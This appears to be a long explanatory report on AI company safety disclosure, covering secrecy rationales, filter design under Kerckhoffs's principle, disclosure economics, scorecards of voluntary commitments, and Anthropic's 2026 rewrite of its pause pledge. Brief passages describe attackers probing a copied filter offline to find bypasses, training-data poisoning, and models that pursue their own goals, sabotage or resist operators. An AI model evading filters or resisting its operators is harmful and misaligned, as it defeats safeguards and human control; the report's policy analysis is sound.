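**Security.** Attackers could use a description of an unrepaired weakness, so a company is right to withhold it until the repair is finished. Google also worries about data poisoning, in which someone who knows where a company gets its training data plants harmful material there. Giving reviewers access adds a small risk, because each of them might leak something or be hacked. A company could reasonably ask them to work on its premises and machines, but it can hardly call the risk intolerable if hundreds of its employees already have the same access.

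**Protecting test questions.** A published test question soon ends up on websites, and later models may learn the answer from them in training. Those models then do well without having the ability the question was meant to measure. So a company has good reason to keep its questions private for as long as it uses them, but this doesn't justify withholding its methods, its scores or a few sample questions.

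Companies that care about clean tests could publish how much of each test appeared in the training data. None of the thirteen did so adequately in 2025. OpenAI did better with GPT-4, despite its secrecy about the model. It admitted that parts of one well-known set of tests had accidentally got into the training data, and it left out those results. For the exams, it also calculated scores without the questions found in the training data, and reported the lower of the two scores. An outside reviewer poses little threat to clean tests and can even help by writing questions that the company never sees.

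**Legal exposure.** AI companies face lawsuits over the books, articles and pictures they used for training, and Anthropic settled one of these cases for $1.5 billion. Saying less about training data lowers a company's legal risk, so the motive for secrecy lasts as long as anyone can still sue. This is the weakest of the five justifications, because secrecy protects the company from people it may have wronged.

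Legal risk is the reason for secrecy that causes the most trouble for confidential review. In the United States, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider may lose the right to keep that advice out of court, and opponents in a lawsuit can demand a reviewer's notes. So a company may well want to withhold legal advice from reviewers. Test results are different, because a court can usually order a company to produce them whether or not a reviewer has seen them.

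These reasons mostly justify withholding details from particular people for a limited time, and none of them justifies keeping safety results from everybody. A company that wants to be careful could say which reason applies to each omission and when it expects to publish.

### Should a filter work even if everyone knows its design?

Security engineers are often suspicious of companies that say they can't explain how their protections work. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured a full description of it. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should need protecting. This is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Designs leak sooner or later, and replacing a whole system is much harder than replacing a key. Publishing a design also lets more people look for mistakes in it. The US government chose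 its main encryption standard, AES, after an open competition in which cryptographers spent years attacking one another's published designs.

Keeping a trained AI filter secret adds some protection, even when its design is good. A filter usually has no equivalent of a cipher's key, which a company could keep secret while publishing everything else. It is often a second AI model, trained on examples to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and it always gets some of them wrong. An attacker with a copy could try millions of wordings on a private computer and then use one that works. Without a copy, the attacker has to experiment on the company's live service, where the company can notice the attempts and close the account.

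This supports withholding the filter's weights, its training examples, the exact score at which it blocks a request, and any successful attack the company hasn't yet fixed. It doesn't support withholding the filter's existence, its general type, or how often it fails. An attacker who hears that the filter misses 4% of dangerous requests learns that repeated attempts may work, which most attackers already assume. A detailed breakdown by topic is riskier to disclose, because it could show attackers where to start.

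Companies can also follow the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing a design. They can give testers the complete details of a filter, ask them to break it, and publish how often they succeed. If the filter stops only testers who don't know how it works, the company should expect to lose that protection eventually, since employees change jobs and attackers learn by trial and error. It should also be able to replace the secret parts quickly after a leak, as Kerckhoffs required for keys.

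Wan and colleagues also think companies can describe the measures that protect model weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point in the index, with little or no loss of security. They note that Anthropic and Google, which both cite security when withholding other items, gave that much detail.

Companies that let anyone download their models can hide less about them. A user who has the weights can study the safeguards trained into the model and often remove them. But these companies still keep other secrets. An analysis in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data.

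### When silence is bad news

Outsiders may be able to learn something from a company's silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, people can learn almost as much from silence as from disclosure.

Suppose five companies measure what share of dangerous requests their filters block, and get 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. Customers know the five results but not which company got which. If nobody publishes, customers will assume that each filter blocks the average, 70%. The two best companies will publish because their results are higher than that. Customers will then assume that the other three filters each block 60%, so the company with 70% publishes as well. The average for the remaining two is 55%, so the company with 60% publishes too. Only the company with 50% stays silent, and customers can infer its result.

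Economists call this unravelling. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains that it depends on disclosure being free and on the audience knowing that the company has the information. Neither is generally true of AI companies. If unravelling worked for AI, disclosure laws would be unnecessary, because any company with a passable result would publish it and everyone would assume the worst of the rest.

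Disclosure can take up staff time, leak methods, help attackers and invite lawsuits. Suppose publishing harms a company as much as a 12-point drop in customers' opinion of its filter. The companies whose filters block 90% and 80% still publish. Customers assume that each of the other three blocks 60%, the average for that group. The company that blocks 70% would end up with the equivalent of 58% if it published, so it doesn't, and customers can't tell its filter from one that blocks 50%. If the harm were equal to only 4 points, all but the worst company would publish. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), the harm from disclosure prevents unravelling only if it is large enough to offset the benefits. A company that says it would like to publish but that the harm would be too great is making a claim about the size of that harm, and outsiders can ask it to explain.

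Silence is also ambiguous when a company may have nothing to disclose. Suppose that publishing is free again, but five more companies have filters with the same range of quality and have never tested them. The two companies that tested their filters and got 60% and 50% can now stay silent and pass for untested ones. Customers' best guess is that each silent company's filter blocks about 66%, which is higher than either company's actual result. Google left the public in this position by publishing its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. According to Stanford HAI, the delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google was keeping its public commitments.

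The argument also depends on a company being able to prove what it says. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the condition for full disclosure is that the sender can prove any true claim. If customers can't check the figure of 90%, the company with 50% can publish "90%" too, and customers can't use the published figures to tell the two apart. This is close to the real situation, since none of the thirteen companies published enough for outsiders to repeat its safeguard tests. A company can also be selective without lying. If it ran twenty tests and published only the fifteen best results, readers who don't know about the other five can't infer anything from their absence.

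People may not draw the right conclusion from silence, even when it ought to be revealing. In a simple game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player could either show a piece of information to another or withhold it. The first players mostly showed good news and hid bad news. Many of the second players were not suspicious enough when shown nothing, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. People judging AI companies get very little such feedback, and someone who wrongly assumes that a silent company has good safeguards may not find out for years, if ever.

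So an omission is not always a sign that a company is hiding a problem. Silence is most suspicious when the company must know the answer and could easily disclose it, such as whether it ran any safety tests before a release. Comparing what close rivals disclose also helps. None of the frontier developers in the 2025 index published the computing power used for its main model's final training run, so Google's silence about it is very weak evidence of how careful Google is. But Anthropic and OpenAI both published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, so Google and Meta, which did not, would have to explain why disclosure was more dangerous for them.

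## Do companies do what they promised?

AI companies keep some safety promises much more reliably than others, and most reliably those that also help them sell their products. The best evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford checked the promises companies made to the Biden administration. Fifteen companies signed originally, and Apple joined them in July 2024.

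### The White House promises

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the commitments' own wording. They then looked for evidence that each of the sixteen companies had done what each item required, which meant 480 judgements. They counted only documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole group settled the disagreements. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

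The companies scored 52% on average in the published version and 53% in the preprint. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. In the preprint, Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, and Apple came last with 13%. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is one item out of 30, so it means very little.

| What the companies promised to do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and pictures so that people can recognise them | 92% |
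| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Have people attack the models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |

The 92% is too high because companies that make no audio or image models got most of those points automatically. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any of the promises.

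All sixteen companies described what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations, a large difference that the average for public reporting obscures. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

Some of the promises were almost too vague to break. For example, the companies committed to "protecting children". The researchers gave Meta the point for this commitment because it had partnered with two child-protection organisations, though they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

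The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* has no figures for what the companies were doing before they signed, so a company that had always tested its models would get the same points as one that started because of its promise. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may help, but the members are also large developers with more models to write about.

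### What a zero means

The researchers gave a company zero on an item when they found no adequate public evidence for it, so a company that did the work but didn't disclose it got the same score as one that did nothing.

This matters most for model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on everything. Apple, one of the eleven, is famously secretive, and it is hard to believe that it would let any employee copy its models and walk out with them. Its zero probably reflects what it publishes more than how secure it is. At a smaller company, the same zero could mean that nobody has worked on the problem yet. Some of the sixteen hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

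The companies promised to protect their weights, but not to tell the public how. They did promise to report publicly, so a company that publishes nothing has not kept that promise. However, the commitments covered only models more powerful than those that existed when the company signed. The comparison was with the best models in the industry for the first seven signatories, and with the company's own best model for the next eight. A company that had released nothing stronger since signing could argue that it didn't owe a report.

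A point can also mislead, because it shows only that a company published a suitable document. The researchers did reject some of the companies' own claims. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared something beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but didn't say whether they covered its AI systems. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each one. This is more useful because it gives critics specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic has kept its commitments.

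### Late and missing documents

Promises to publish something are easier to check than other promises. There were several lapses in 2025, most of them reported by TIME or by Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

| Product | Release | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | It had tested the product rigorously |
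| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short version 22 days later, fuller version after 34 days | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 42 days later | None |

Google's explanation was weak. A senior product director said the company had run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model left its experimental stage. But according to TIME, Google had by then offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The fuller document later reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

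On 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers of its models. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. It also named three other testers. But Google had given the institute the model only after releasing it, so the institute's check could not have informed the decision to release.

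PauseAI accused Google of violating the "spirit" of the Seoul commitments by reporting late, and of explicitly violating them by not saying whether governments had taken part in testing, even when reporters asked. The second charge is stronger, because Google could have kept that promise with a single sentence.

xAI's record in 2025 was worse. It published a draft safety framework in February and gave itself until 10 May to finish it. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that it had missed the date, citing the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The final framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, more than three months late. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date. When Fortune (2025) asked in July whether a safety document for Grok 4 existed, the company didn't respond.

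xAI's changes to its safety framework mattered more than the delay in finishing it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the final version did not. Before finishing the framework, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests were above the draft's thresholds.

xAI has since become more punctual. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August 2026, the same day that SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the launch. Five days later the company corrected several of the results, including those on self-harm. But a prompt model card isn't always much of a safety report. In the card for the previous model, Grok 4.5, xAI stated that the main purpose was to detail the model's capabilities.

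OpenAI published nothing about GPT-4.1 on the grounds that its reasoning models did better on many tests. A weaker model adds less danger, so this distinction is sensible if a company draws it in advance, but it is less convincing when the company decides at launch which models count.

In May 2026, in a document written to comply with California law, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, an omission noticed by the Midas Project. OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.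 It had assessed both models under that framework, and had put Astra in the highest risk category for hacking. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. For at least that category, OpenAI had not published the rating it promised.

Chinese companies publish far less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The developers had published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine by launch. Most of these gaps are not broken promises, because only Z.ai and MiniMax of the nine signed the Seoul commitments, and many of the models came out before anyone had signed anything. The companies may also have tested models without publishing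 the results.

### Grading twelve frameworks

Other researchers have graded the promises themselves. In December 2025 SaferAI assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. SaferAI took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under finding, measuring and reducing risks, and governing the whole process. One researcher scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and others reviewed the scores.

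In the revised version, Anthropic came first with 34%, a point below its original score. OpenAI had 33%, and the United Arab Emirates company G42 was third with 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI set a deliberately demanding standard and acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field, which hasn't had decades of accidents to learn from, as aviation has.

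It is fairer to judge companies against what they have shown to be possible. SaferAI combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into an imaginary framework, which scored 54%. A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying its rivals' best practices. The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary framework scored 75% and the median company 20%. Companies could appoint a senior risk officer without any new science, but most frameworks don't mention one, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

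Copying wouldn't fix every weakness. Almost no company had committed to looking for kinds of danger not already on its list. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used words such as "severe" without defining them. Plans for keeping control of a model that resists its operators mostly described research yet to be done. Many frameworks also left the biggest decisions open, with only a promise that the company "may consider" a pause in development.

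The scores cover only what the frameworks contain, not whether the companies follow them. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write the framework that came third. The reasoning behind each judgement is public and the score may still be right, but SaferAI's involvement is a reason to give G42's placing less weight than the others.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute looks at companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its Summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains and gave that evidence to seven outside reviewers, mostly academics. Each reviewer gave companies letter grades in the domains they knew about and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain results.

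| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
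| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers thought no company had one. "Current harms" covers results on safety tests, privacy, serious incidents and military use.

Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six domains. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it tested for a broader range of dangers and worked with a wider variety of outside testers, although the top three companies all got a C+ in that domain. The reviewers still found large gaps. No company had run controlled trials of how much its current flagship model helped people do harm. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its own staff's use of a model, and it admitted that this testing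 had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

The letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI's average of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and xAI's 0.65 was just short of a D-. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the reviewers all agreed or some gave a B and others a D.

Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The two editions aren't quite comparable, because the institute had added serious incidents and military use to the index. For the first time since the first edition, xAI hadn't answered the institute's questionnaire. The reviewers also gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, partly because of reports that Grok had produced sexual images of real people, including children.

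Some companies dispute the grades. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) asked for comment on the previous edition, xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated message.

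### How far the scorecards agree

Anthropic and OpenAI were the top two in all three assessments. The assessments differ on Google and Meta. Google was ten percentage points ahead of Meta on the White House promises and well ahead in the index, but Meta's framework scored one point more than Google's. SaferAI explains that Meta made firmer commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, while Google used more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". These results are compatible, because a company with a vague policy can still publish more test results than a rival with a precise one. A one-point difference is also too small to matter when the scores depend on judgement.

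The three assessments' agreement on which companies rank highest is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share some evidence and methods. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's research to prepare its evidence on safety frameworks, though the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. The White House researchers modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which two of them had worked on. More importantly, all three assessments relied heavily on what companies publish. If Anthropic and OpenAI publish more than the other companies, they would rank highest in all three even if they were no more careful.

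The graders also have views and connections. The White House study came from universities, and one of its authors had a Stanford fellowship. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and Axios noted that several of its reviewers share those concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that lobbies for AI regulation. People who think such risks are exaggerated would probably give existential safety less than a sixth of the overall grade. However, the institute shows little sign of favouring its backers, as it gave a failing grade to the company of Elon Musk, an early supporter.

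### Raising a grade without raising safety

A company could improve its score in all three assessments just by publishing more. This would be easiest with the White House promises. If the eleven companies that scored zero on model weight security each described the security they already have, the average score would rise even though their security hadn't changed. In SaferAI's assessment, a company would gain points by replacing "we may consider" with "we will", whether or not it intended to follow through.

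The index is harder to influence by publishing policies, because reviewers also look at test results and incidents, such as the reports about Grok's images. But one of its 37 indicators rewards companies for answering the institute's questionnaire, which shows some willingness to be open. Another rewards them for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which mostly shows agreement with a political position. The index also leaves out how well companies protect model weights, because they disclose so little about it. A company that spends heavily on that protection might therefore get the same grade as one that spends nothing.

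Still, a company that publishes a precise promise risks complaints or fines if it breaks it. OpenAI faced a complaint about missing risk tiers only because it had said it would assign them, and California can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework. SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments can expose companies to legal liability, but argues that this is part of a framework's purpose. So points for a firm promise are better evidence of a company's care than points for a general description of good practice, provided that someone checks whether the company keeps the promise and it faces consequences if it doesn't.

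Scorecards may also change what companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's questionnaire was already affecting discussions inside companies, and pointed out that more than half now answer it, though hardly any were interested at first. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and filling in a questionnaire takes little effort. Better evidence would be a company changing a specific practice after a bad grade and letting an outsider confirm the change.

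## What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its protections fell behind. It had not announced a pause under that promise, and it gave competition as the main reason for withdrawing it. Keeping the promise could have meant losing its place among the leading AI companies, while its promises to publish safety documents required fairly little sacrifice.

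### The pledge and its escape clause

Under the pledge, Anthropic could not train a model that needed level 3 protections until those protections were ready. When it revised the policy in October 2024, Anthropic described the original as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The company repeated that description in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which stayed in force until the 2026 rewrite.

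The exceptions to Anthropic's pledge changed more than the pledge's wording did. According to GovAI, Anthropic reserved the right in 2023 to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help defend against it. In 2024 the company widened the exception so that it could lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then argue to the US government for regulation. An ordinary competitor moving quickly could trigger the new exception, so from then on the pledge depended on what competitors did.

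Anthropic put the exception in a footnote. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eleven notable changes from October 2024, but not the wider exception.

Many people thought the pledge was firmer than it was. Anthropic employees said the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, and one critic recalled hearing this from them more than a dozen times. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in October 2023 that policies like this one were a better route to a pause than demanding one immediately. GovAI concluded that Anthropic had given the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

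Anthropic also loosened several smaller promises before 2026. After the first year it admitted to a few lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and then extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first applied that standard to a new model. It said that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. That argument is reasonable, but a standard doesn't constrain a company much if the company can change it a week before having to meet it.

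### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it promises to do itself grows with the danger. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing level 3 protections. If a model could help expert teams make new and worse weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers secure their models against even well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. But it promises only that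 its own protections will be at least as strong as its current ones and apply to a wider range of uses. If AI could automate the work of top research teams, the company says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

GovAI stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any protection already in place. Anthropic gave up promises about future models, which were the ones likely to be expensive. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explaining why.

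Anthropic replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Some were easy, such as launching ambitious research projects on security, which the company had done by 2 April. Another goal was to get past its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system whose results it compared with those of recent bounties. When Anthropic set this goal, it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding, so this was a real test, though the company also ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

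Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. A report needs outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. In version 3.0, a highly capable model was one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic could therefore cut most of the evidence from a report on a slightly weaker model without having to show that evidence to any outsider. It has run pilot reviews anyway, including one by METR.

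### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy again in April (twice), May and July. On 2 December 2026, it still listed the July version, 3.4, as current.

In version 3.1 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. It now adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require it. Outsiders can learn something about the company's attitude from this, but every company is free to pause, and considering a pause is easy. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside review.

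Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Now a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. The new threshold is more precise, but it is hard to say whether a model would reach it sooner, because it requires less harm and arguably more help.

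Version 3.4 has a larger effect on outside review, because it changes the definition of "highly capable". A model now meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose AI tools make progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress decline enough that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic has decided that this wouldn't count, reasoning that the threshold is for runaway acceleration and there would be none. But the change also means that a company relying heavily on AI for its research could go longer without a compulsory review.

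Under the same version, Anthropic must now publicly disclose every redaction in a Risk Report. But it need only show the complete report to 200 employees, where it had previously promised to show it to everyone with regular clearance. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information as reasons for reducing staff access.

### Why neither company pauses alone

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company stops to improve its protections and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

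A simple game shows the problem. Companies A and B are equally advanced, and each must decide whether to pause for a year. Each cell contains two invented numbers for how good the outcome is, first for A and then for B, counting both profit and safety.

| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A carries on | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B pauses, company A gets a payoff of 3 by pausing too and 4 by carrying on and taking B's customers. If B carries on, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by carrying on. A therefore does better by carrying on whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both carry on and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies in July.

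A promise to pause isn't believable in this game, because each company would gain by breaking it. If a regulator could impose a penalty of more than 1 point for carrying on, both companies would pause, and both would be better off.

The conclusion depends on the numbers, and one could dispute several of them. Perhaps A is so worried about dangerous AI that it values a joint pause at 4 and carrying on while B pauses at only 3. It would then want to pause if it thought B more likely than not to do the same. In that case the companies would need a way to check on each other more than they would need penalties, and secrecy about training would make checking harder.

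The game also assumes that the companies choose only once. If they face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the other did, each can agree to pause for as long as the other does. With the numbers in the table, this agreement can hold if each company thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round. It would break down if the companies expected that the first company to build far more powerful AI would win for good.

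On the other hand, the table may be too optimistic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, doesn't think the present situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. If B would rather race than pause together, exchanging promises won't help, and only outside pressure could stop B.

The game explains why pausing alone would be bad for the company, but Anthropic also claims that it would be bad for the world. For that to be true, Anthropic has to be more careful than the companies that would replace it, its safety research has to depend on having the best models, and its own progress must not speed up everyone else too much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, but accepts that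 being ahead "also accelerates the field" (Amodei, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objects that Anthropic also draws other companies into the race for superintelligence, and that its own practices are still badly inadequate (Mowshowitz, 2026).

People also disagree about how governments would react if one company paused alone. GovAI thinks a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted the collective action the company wants. Karnofsky expects that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. Neither view has been properly tested. Anthropic itself wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which careful companies stop while others race on, had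 "not yet arisen".

### Marginal risk

The race argument changes what a company has to show before releasing a model. Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable. Under the new one, it can also argue from marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

Suppose five companies sell chatbots that are equally helpful to someone trying to make a weapon. If one company withdraws its chatbot, the person will use one of the other four, so the marginal risk from each chatbot is close to zero. All five companies can truthfully report this even if together they have made an attack much more likely, which may leave nobody responsible for the total risk.

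Anthropic has placed some conditions on using marginal risk to justify going ahead. If it partly relies on this argument when it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, it must explain how its models and protections compare with those of competitors, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. Such an admission would give regulators a strong reason to act, but the company would still be releasing the model.

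### Thresholds that nobody wants to reach

Anthropic also argues that the old pledge discouraged honesty. A company that has to pause when its model crosses a threshold has a strong motive to decide that the model hasn't crossed it, and the evidence is often unclear enough to allow this. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time the results arrive.

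Anthropic resisted this temptation in May 2025, when it applied level 3 protections as a precaution, without having established that its model needed them. Anthropic says it built better filters because of the pledge, and Karnofsky adds that the pledge helped get many departments to cooperate on work that some would otherwise have neglected. But the level 3 protections were feasible. According to RAND, stopping the most capable governments from stealing a model is "currently not possible". People read security requirements into the higher levels that Karnofsky saw no way to meet within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it just as severely.

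Events just before the rewrite support both the company and its critics. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully do the work of a junior AI researcher. If the model had reached that threshold, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this level of ability was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Anthropic could argue that the episode shows how a badly designed threshold distorts decisions, while a critic could argue that the company dropped a requirement just as it was about to apply.

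Anthropic could have kept the penalty and dealt with its motive to deny that a model had crossed the line by letting someone with no stake in the launch decide. It says, however, that there are no well-established organisations for reviewing Risk Reports. Removing the penalty also left a weaker form of the motive, because the company still decides when its models are capable enough to require an outside review.

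### Was it a broken promise?

Critics said that Anthropic had broken a promise that people had relied on, including some who chose their careers because of it. They had expected the company to improve its tests and protections over time, not to remove the obligation to stop. Some added that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever a pause seems unwise.

Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal, because nobody had written one like it before. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, and said its main goals were to make companies work harder on protections, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause, he said, was never one of them. METR's original proposal also included an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. He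 accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and wished the first version had done less to create that impression. But he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or of who had made important decisions because of those promises.

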